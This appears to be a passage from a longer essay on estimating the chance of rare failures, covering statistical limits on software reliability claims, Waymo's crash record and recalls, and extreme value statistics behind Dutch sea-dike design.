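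Littlewood and Strigini admit that equal weights are unrealistic. Equal weights favour high failure rates, since far more values of λ lie above any given rate than below it. A common alternative weights each rate by 1/λ, but this puts so much weight near zero that the probabilities don't add up to a finite total when the test has shown no failures.

They therefore tried observers with real prior beliefs, using a family of distributions with two adjustable numbers, a and b. An observer with such a prior reasons roughly as if they had already watched the system for b hours and seen a failures. The survival probability becomes:

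((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the earlier result. Suppose the software must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. With a prior of a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the chance of survival is 50% after the test, but it was already 45.8% before, so the test added only about four percentage points. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance also reaches 50%, but it was 49.9% before the test.

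The same thing happens with other priors, because of how conditional probability works:

chance of surviving t more hours = (prior chance of surviving t₀ + t hours) / (prior chance of surviving t₀ hours)

Passing a test can therefore multiply an observer's belief in a long failure-free life by at most 1 divided by the chance they gave the software of passing. In the first example that chance was about 92%, so passing could barely change the observer's belief. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after a thousand-hour test must have believed in it beforehand is slightly too strong. A pessimist who gave the software a 25% chance of passing and a 12.5% chance of lasting a million hours would also end up 50% confident that it would last that long. But developers seldom submit software for certification when they expect it to fail within 1,000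 hours, so in practice most of the confidence in a million-hour life has to come from the observer's prior belief.

The record of the development method might justify such a strong prior. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that the next system will also be sufficiently reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it would take 98 to reach 99%. Even this assumes that the new system is like the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones were that reliable. Mathematical proof might also justify the prior, but a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong.

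### Starting from one stated belief

Later work accepts that prior beliefs matter and tries to limit the error they can cause. Experts find it very hard to state a complete prior distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) therefore ask experts for only one point on it and assume the worst about the rest. This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

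Some systems, such as a reactor's protection system, act only when called on, so their failure rate is measured per demand. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that this rate is no higher than 0.0005. In the worst case consistent with that statement, there is a 99% probability that the rate is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% probability that the system fails on every demand. The probability of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0105, which is 21 times the expert's upper bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% probability that the system always fails.

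Testing quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities, since a system that always fails can't pass even one test. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case failure rate falls to 0.000573, but it can never fall below 0.0005 because the expert never claimed that any lower rate is likely.

An expert who thinks the software may have no faults can justify a lower worst case. By the formula in the paper, 1,000 demands without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.000504 if the expert says nothing about perfection, and to 0.000032 if 90 points of the same 99% confidence are confidence that the software has no faults. The difference comes from the prior alone, so the method doesn't solve Littlewood and Strigini's problem, though it does make clear which belief the result depends on.

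### The probability of perfection

*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines software as perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment, however long it runs. A claim of perfection may be more believable than a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. A program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit might be simple enough for its developers to get completely right. For a very complex program, an expert would have to accept that faults remain and then argue that they will almost never cause a failure.

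If software is perfect, its chance of failing also doesn't grow with the number of demands. To be 99% sure that a system will survive 100 demands, an assessor has to know that it fails on no more than about 1 in 10,000 demands. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 demands and 1 in a million for 10,000. But an assessor who is 99% confident that the software is perfect can be 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

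Littlewood and Rushby applied this idea to systems with two channels, a complex one that does the main job and a very simple one that can put the system in a safe state. The two channels' failure rates can't simply be multiplied, for the same reasons that voting fails, but Littlewood and Rushby showed that one can multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel is *imperfect*. This works because whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives next, and the calculation pessimistically assumes that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

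*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through an example. If both probabilities are 1 in 1,000, their product is 1 in a million. But an engineer who misunderstood the requirements could cause both channels to fail at once, and British nuclear practice doesn't allow claims below 1 in 100,000 for the probability of such common causes. Adding that minimum to the product gives a total of about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the common cause.

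Justifying the probability of perfection is the hard part. A clean test record can't distinguish perfect software from software that fails extremely rarely, as Zhao acknowledges. Evidence from proofs could help, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

### Sizewell B

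Statistical testing works well when the target is modest and the system rarely has to act. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England has a software-based primary protection system and a simpler hardware secondary system. In the early 1990s the software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, the occasions when it has to act. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger reliability claim than before. Regulators accepted this figure because of how the developers had written and analysed the software. Statistical tests supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

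For 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands, the software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. Testers have to draw these demands from the *operational profile*, the expected pattern of use, so that each kind of emergency appears in the same proportion as in real operation. They also need a way to detect every failure. Deliberately awkward cases may find more bugs, but their pass rate can't be used to estimate the failure rate in real operation.

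A reactor protection system rarely faces a demand, meaning a situation in which it must act. With one demand a year, 4,602 tests represent as many demands as 4,602 years of operation, an advantage that testers of flight-control software don't have. Forty years of reactor operation would bring only 40 demands, and at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per demand, the software would have about a 4% chance of failing at least once. That would be alarming if nothing else could shut the reactor down, so the second shutdown system matters as much as the tests. Under British guidelines at the time of Littlewood and Strigini's first paper, assessors were never to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

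### Twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. Requirements had also tightened. The protection system of a proposed new British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole.

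They also said that other authors had often misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no claim about software is credible. They had meant that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

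### The dispute over safety standards

Safety standards disagree about whether to use this kind of statistics. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a table of how many hours of failure-free operation support each level of reliability. The table lists 3 billion hours for the most demanding level, at 95% confidence. The aviation guideline DO-178C assigns no failure rates to software and relies on strict rules for developing and checking it.

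In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) side with aviation. They object mainly to the assumption that the chance of failure is the same on every run. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and fails when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 runs without a failure, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below about 1 in 22,000 per run, but the next run is certain to fail. A program that can't handle 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on the next leap day. Daniels and Tudor add that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that any of them will run for two hours.

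Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples don't meet the conditions of the method they are meant to discredit. Testers must define a trial, including its starting state, and must have reason to think that earlier trials don't affect later ones. A reactor shutdown device that clears its memory before each use can meet these conditions, but a program that carries a counter from one run to the next can't. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) treats the leap-day example as a textbook mistake, because anyone testing software that depends on the date needs a proper sample of the dates on which it will run.

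The reply is right about the statistics, but it assumes that the testers know the date matters. Daniels and Tudor make the more practical objection that it is very difficult to identify everything in the environment that can affect a program, and better sampling won't help with an influence nobody has thought of.

They propose relying instead on good development practice and mathematical verification. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes a verification tool that the paper praises. As evidence, they point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under the aviation guidelines failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but point out that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical. Both also accept, as they did in 1993, that nobody can demonstrate the most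 extreme failure rates before a system enters service.

Even the flight record is too short to demonstrate the billion-hour target. Zhao notes that the Airbus A320 family had made some 80 million flights by 2013, apparently without a critical failure of its flight-control systems. If we generously treat these as independent flights with unchanged software, the zero-failure bound is about 1 failure in 27 million flights. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, the average flight would have had to last more than 37 hours.

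The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. Daniels and Tudor mention the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the requirements called for the software to push the nose fully down after a sensor failure. The software would have passed every time in a test that compared its output with those requirements.

Their point about a million one-hour runs matters most for systems that operate continuously. Littlewood and Strigini say that methods for testing software that keeps information in memory have existed since at least 1997. If a flight computer restarts before every departure, for instance, testers can treat each flight as one run. A system that runs for months without restarting has no such natural unit, and testers who count its hours as separate trials have to show that its hazard rate doesn't rise as it runs.

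## Self-driving cars

Makers of airliner flight software need evidence that it is trustworthy before the first passengers board. Developers of self-driving cars have been able to start with small fleets in a few cities, count the crashes and then expand, so most of their miles come from deployment. They now have strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Each software update or new city also makes the earlier miles less relevant.

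### 275 million miles

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe. They treated each mile as a run that passes with probability R, and applied the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence:

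1 − R^n = 0.95, with R = 1 − 0.0000000109

n = ln 0.05 / ln R ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating an improvement, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. A much safer fleet would need far fewer miles. A fleet with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 578 million miles with two deaths or fewer, while one that was 80% safer would have an 87% chance.

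The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. It counts about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes, which would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles makes a bigger difference. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, points out that American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that drove exactly like the average person would look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

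### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and were adding about 4 million a week.

Those 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the RAND distance, but they don't settle the question about deaths. Over that distance, human drivers at the 2013 national rate would cause about three deaths and would have a 5% chance of causing none. So even a record with no deaths would barely meet the usual standard of evidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatalities separately, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

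There is plenty of data on the less severe outcomes. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
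|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, also found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The serious-injury figure is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a small count, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average number of such crashes over that distance. The true reduction could therefore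 be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, if the human figure is right.

Single cities have less data still. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of none. The zero-failure bound for Atlanta is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Among crashes in which an airbag inflated, Waymo had fewer head-on collisions than expected (9 against 13) and fewer secondary crashes (19 against 30), but neither difference was statistically significant.

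### Disputes over the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have criticized the data as narrow, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. It also acknowledges that its cities get little snow, that it can't adjust for the time of day, and that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit each city.

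Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas a robotaxi passenger's alternative is probably a sober professional. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that there are no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. (Chen and Shladover did compare Waymo's crash rate with that of Uber drivers in San Francisco in 2024.) The objection is fair, but it can't explain a gap this large. Kalra and Paddock cite national figures in which alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if serious-injury crashes followed the same pattern and we removed all of these, about 27 of the 58 would remain, nine times as many as Waymo had.

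Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and they sometimes carry no one who could get hurt. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, checked the effect of newer cars using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. As for empty cars, Waymo says that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

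*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need to estimate mileage. The types that Waymo says it has reduced most make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes. This supports the company's account of which crashes its cars avoid, but doesn't show how often they crash.

### Using near misses to predict crashes

Since deaths are too rare to count, researchers look for more common events that might predict them. Traffic engineers often use near misses, which they measure by *time to collision*, the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind a stopped lorry and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

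The simplest way to predict severe events from minor ones is to assume a fixed ratio between them, but this can be badly wrong. In Waymo's own figures, about 1 in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark causes a serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes predicts ten serious ones, but Waymo had about three. The mix of crashes probably explains part of the gap, since nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions.

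Extreme value models fit a curve to the closest near misses and extend it to zero, so they don't need a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with a time to collision below three seconds, 1,000 below two seconds and 100 below one second. The count falls tenfold with each second, so if the pattern continues, about ten encounters will end in a crash. Real models estimate the shape of the curve from the data instead of assuming a constant factor.

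In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko used an extreme value model to estimate the probability of right-angle crashes at city intersections. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and used no crash records, according to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018). A few hours or days of video are usually enough for such a model, according to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023). *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the approach to simulated traffic and cites two earlier studies in which extreme value models predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did.

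Predicting deaths takes a further step, because a time to collision of zero can mean anything from a scratched bumper to a fatal crash. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo had to report to the regulator, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

The method also assumes that crashes are the most extreme near misses, as *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states explicitly. This is reasonable for late braking, since a driver who often brakes slightly too late will sometimes brake much too late. The assumption fails when severe crashes have a different cause. If a car's near misses come from late braking in heavy traffic but its fatal crashes come from a rare sensor fault, better brakes will reduce the near misses, and therefore the predicted number of deaths, but not the actual number.

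### A software update

Strictly speaking, a car with new software is a new system that has driven no miles. At 4 million miles a week, a new release would need nearly four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it has no more of these crashes per mile than human drivers. It would need about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles required to show the same for deaths.

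Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all the earlier miles would waste evidence. Waymo pools every release in its published record. It argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it tests each release separately before deployment. The pooled record is good evidence about Waymo's releases on average, but one bad release may not show up in that average. Conservative Bayesian inference could give the earlier miles partial weight if someone could justify a stated level of confidence that the new release is no worse than the earlier ones.

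Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a faulty release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and said the behaviour had appeared only with that release.

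The first known case happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company replaced the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. If the previous 100 million miles had been free of this behaviour, the zero-failure bound would have put its rate below 3 per 100 million miles. The fleet drove 2 or 3 million miles a week that autumn, so 12 citations in seven weeks is about 20 to 30 times that limit.

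The earlier miles may have included some of these failures. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so some may have had another cause. The number of stopped school buses encountered would be a better measure of exposure than miles, since a car that drives all through July will meet few school buses. A model of near misses would probably not have given much warning, because passing a stopped bus produces a short time to collision only if someone is in the way.

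The repaired software had no record of its own, so the repair created the same problem again. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

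### New places and new roads

Moving to a new city can expose a weakness even if the software stays the same. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

This happened in San Antonio, where Waymo had not yet launched its fully driverless service as of December 2025. The company had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, nearly all of them elsewhere. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the weakness had probably been present for years without causing an incident serious enough for a recall. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduces the distribution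 shift by limiting when and where the cars drive, but it works only for dangers the company already knows about.

Freeways brought another new hazard, which the record on city streets could do little to predict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases, on just three days, in which Waymos drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, and the other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

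Failures cluster like this because all the cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads a set of cones, the next may misread it too. A fleet of nearly 4,000 cars therefore provides far fewer than 4,000 independent tests of how the software handles a particular closure. Clustering also makes the danger harder to estimate in advance, because a fleet can go weeks without a failure and then have seven in a day.

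Waymo finished installing new software on 29 June, after it had begun returning to freeways. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times between 1 October and late November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of these cases came on 9 November, three days after the company tightened its limits on where the cars could drive. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. Waymo said that none of the closed-lane cases caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed its published crash rates even if those rates had included freeways.

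## Sea dikes in the Netherlands

Extreme value theory, which traffic researchers use to predict crashes from near misses, is best known for its use in the Netherlands, where about a third of the land lies below sea level. After a catastrophic flood in 1953, a government committee chose a water level that the sea was expected to exceed about once in 10,000 years, and engineers designed the country's most important dikes to withstand that level. The mathematicians who advised the committee had 69 years of measurements.

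On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,835 people. At Hoek van Holland, the water reached 3.85 m above the Dutch reference level, which is roughly mean sea level. The previous record there was 3.28 m, set in 1894. *The 1953 Great Flood*, a chapter from a book on extreme risks, explains that engineers used to build dikes about half a metre higher than the highest recorded water level. At Hoek van Holland, that rule would have given a height of 3.78 m, 7 cm below the level the flood reached.

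### Five metres

The government appointed the Delta Committee within three weeks. The committee first chose a water level on physical grounds (Delta Committee, 1962). On 1 February the tide alone would have brought the water to 0.81 m, and the storm added 3.04 m. The storm had been adding 3.30 m a few hours before high water, and two weeks earlier the tide alone could have reached 1.25 m. If that surge had coincided with that tide, the water might have reached about 4.5 m. Meteorologists couldn't rule out even worse storms. The committee settled on 5 m as its starting point and then asked how often the sea would exceed it.

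In 1939 an engineer called Wemelsfelder had found a way to answer such questions. For each water level, he counted how many high tides per year had exceeded it, and plotted the logarithm of that number against the level. The points lay close to a straight line, which he could extend past the highest flood on record. The committee did the same with data from 1859 to 1958. It had plenty of points up to about 3 m, but only two floods had gone higher, and many different lines fitted the data. The committee adopted a "working line" on which the sea had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 5 m in any year, or 1% per century. Its advisers at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam called 5 m "not entirely unacceptable" as an estimate, "although on the low side".

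Central Holland got the full 5 m standard. For the south-west and much of the north, the committee accepted a design level 20 or 30 cm lower, which the sea was about two and a half times as likely to exceed.

The sea had not reached 5 m in the mathematicians' 69 years of data, so the zero-failure bound puts the yearly chance of reaching that level below about 4%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years of records with no such level, so counting floods could not have justified that figure. The 1 in 10,000 figure is more than 400 times lower than the bound from the data, and that difference comes from an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

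The committee was uneasy about explaining this to the public, fearing that people would read "once every 125,000 years" as a promise of safety for the next 125,000 years. According to Kruizinga and Lewis, quoted in *The 1953 Great Flood*, it agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report to the minister. The final report is more open than this suggests, since it prints several other curves beside the working line and says that they also fit acceptably.

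### The largest value in a block

Extreme value theory gives a mathematical reason to expect tails to have certain shapes. In the older version of the method, called *block maxima*, statisticians divide a record into blocks, usually years, and keep only the highest value from each.

Suppose a block contains n independent values. Their maximum, M, stays below a given level only if all n values do, so the probability of this is the probability for a single value raised to the power n. As n grows, M moves towards the top of the range, so statisticians shift or rescale it to give its distribution a stable shape. The table shows the results for three simple distributions.

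| Single values | Highest of n values | Limit as n grows | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X > x) = e^(−x) | P(M ≤ ln n + y) = (1 − e^(−y)/n)^n | exp(−e^(−y)) | Gumbel |
| P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x above 1 | P(M ≤ n^(1/a) × y) = (1 − y^(−a)/n)^n | exp(−y^(−a)) | Fréchet |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | P(M ≤ 1 − y/n) = (1 − y/n)^n | exp(−y) | Weibull |

Each row uses the fact that (1 − c/n)^n approaches e^(−c) as n grows. In the first row, large values become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up. The distribution in the second row has a heavy tail, so extreme values become rare only slowly. The distribution in the third row has a hard upper limit, and y measures how far the maximum is below it.

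Fisher and Tippett identified these three limits in 1928, and Gnedenko proved in 1943 that if the rescaled maximum settles into any distribution that still has some spread, it must be one of these three types. The central limit theorem gives a similar result for averages. A statistician doesn't need to know the full distribution of water levels, only which of the three types its maximum approaches. The maximum of values drawn from a bell curve, for example, approaches the Gumbel type.

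Using block maxima wastes data, because a year with three great storms contributes only one number, the same as a calm year. This was one reason why van Dantzig, Hemelrijk and colleagues preferred another method in *Beschouwingen over stormvloeden en getijbeweging*, the Mathematical Centre's study for the committee. Yearly maxima would have left them with 69 of about 49,000 recorded high tides.

### Everything above a threshold

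The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold u and study how far each one exceeds it. In the 1970s, Balkema and de Haan and, separately, Pickands proved that this leads to the same three types. Whenever the maxima settle into one of the three limits, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

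The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines how the tail behaves for larger excesses. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which is Wemelsfelder's straight line.

ξ determines how the average overshoot of floods that pass a given level changes as that level rises. If ξ is zero, the average overshoot is the same at every level. If ξ is negative, it shrinks as the level rises and reaches zero at a hard limit of σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the average overshoot grows, so the higher a flood has already risen, the further it is likely to go. When ξ is 0.5 or more, the true variance is infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound on the tail.

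The formula leads to the *return level* x_T, the level that the process exceeds on average once in T years. If there are λ exceedances of the threshold per year, the number per year that also exceed x_T is λ times the probability above. Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for the level gives:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

For ξ = 0, this becomes u + σ ln(λT).

Consider an invented coast where the sea exceeds 2 m once a year on average and σ is 0.3 m.

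| ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.62 m | 3.11 m | 3.50 m | 3.81 m |
| 0 | 2.69 m | 3.38 m | 4.07 m | 4.76 m |
| 0.1 | 2.78 m | 3.75 m | 4.99 m | 6.54 m |

The three 10-year levels are within 16 cm of one another, but the 10,000-year levels differ by up to 2.73 m. If ξ is −0.1, the sea can never rise above a 5 m dike. If ξ is 0, it will do so about once in 22,000 years, and if ξ is 0.1, about once in 1,000 years.

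Records of ordinary length are barely enough to distinguish these cases. With n exceedances, the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. If the true value were zero, 69 years of records on the invented coast would give a standard error of about 0.12, and a 95% interval would typically run from about −0.24 to 0.24. Narrowing that to ±0.1 would take nearly 400 years of records. A lower threshold would supply more data, but the theorem applies only above a high threshold, and the extra values might come from weather that has little to do with great floods.

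### Choosing the right storms

The method assumes that the exceedances are independent, that the process is stationary, and that a single mechanism produces all the extremes, so that moderate values are informative about huge ones. The third assumption affected the Dutch calculation most.

Van Dantzig and colleagues began by plotting all the high tides. Above 1.5 m, the points lay close to a straight line on which the frequency fell tenfold for every 0.55 m. Extending the line gave a yearly chance of about 1 in 140,000 that the sea would exceed 5 m. But the highest floods had come more often than the line implied, and the yearly maxima didn't fit it. The line was too steep because the record combined winter tides with a great many summer tides, which almost never include the highest of the year.

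Keeping only November to January helped, but winter storms also vary in kind, so a meteorologist, van der Ham, picked out the low-pressure systems that had followed potentially dangerous tracks. The mathematicians kept the highest tide from each, which left 332 values. This also made the values more nearly independent, because one storm can raise several tides in a row. On the new line, the chance of exceeding a given level fell tenfold for roughly every 0.75 m of added height. The yearly chance of exceeding 5 m was about 1 in 6,700, roughly 21 times the previous estimate, and the 10,000-year level was 5.13 m.

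The selection seems well justified, because the meteorologist chose the storms by their tracks and season rather than by how high the water rose. But the mathematicians also assumed a straight line, setting ξ to zero instead of estimating it. They knew of physical reasons for the curve to bend downwards at very high levels, but they kept it straight because the data showed slight signs of an upward bend. The line's slope corresponds to a σ of about 0.33 m, close to the value on the invented coast, so a small error in ξ could have changed their answer by a metre or more.

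When a record contains several kinds of storm, hydrologists can fit a curve to each kind and add up the yearly rates. Suppose ordinary storms exceed 2 m once a year with a σ of 0.2 m, and a more violent kind does so once in 50 years with a σ of 0.4 m, both with ξ = 0. The violent storms cause only 2% of the floods above 2 m, but about 20% of those above 3 m and 97% of those above 5 m. A 69-year record would contain one or two violent storms, so a single curve fitted to all the floods would mostly describe the ordinary storms, even though the violent ones cause most of the highest floods. The same problem arises when researchers extrapolate to the rare outputs of language models.

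### "Stationarity is dead"

A dike's yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 also holds only while its height relative to the sea stays the same. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, estimated that the Dutch dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 0.7 m per century, because the land was subsiding, the sea was rising and the dikes themselves were settling. He stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the yearly chance of a flood above a given height falls tenfold for every 0.75 m, a dike that loses 0.7 m will face almost nine times its original chance of a flood above its top. His calculation therefore included the cost of raising the dikes again at regular intervals.

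PreventionWeb's *Sea level on Dutch coast rose further in 2022* reports that the average level that year, corrected for wind and tides, was the highest on record. In 2008 a new Delta Committee advised planning for a rise of 0.65 to 1.3 m by 2100. By van Dantzig's line, a rise of 1.3 m would make floods above any given height about 54 times as frequent.

That same year, Milly and six colleagues argued in "Stationarity Is Dead", an article in *Science*, that human-caused climate change is altering both the averages and the extremes of rainfall and river flow. They concluded that water managers should stop assuming by default that nature varies within fixed limits, and use models whose probabilities change over time. In the simplest of these, the centre of the distribution moves by a fixed amount each year, and the statistician estimates that amount along with σ and ξ.

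Some hydrologists objected. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis replied in 2014 that "stationarity is immortal", because it is a property of models rather than of nature. A stationary process with a long memory can drift for decades in a way that looks like a trend. They added that a model that changes over time is useful for prediction only if someone can say how the change will continue. Serinaldi and Kilsby published "Stationarity is undead" in 2015. They worried that each extra parameter makes estimates from a short record more uncertain, so a model with a trend may predict worse than one without unless independent evidence supports the trend.

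Their warning applies more strongly to storms than to sea level. There is a known physical reason for average sea level to rise, and gauges measure it well every year. A trend in the most violent storms would have to be estimated from a handful of events. The Dutch treat the two separately. De Valk and van den Brink (2023), in *Update van de statistiek van extreme zeewaterstand en wind*, a report for the Dutch weather service KNMI, correct the gauge records for the long-term trend and calculate return levels for the reference year 2019. This accounts for the rising sea but still assumes that storms stay much as they were. Bank losses are harder to treat this way, since their volatility can change within weeks.

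### Eight thousand simulated years
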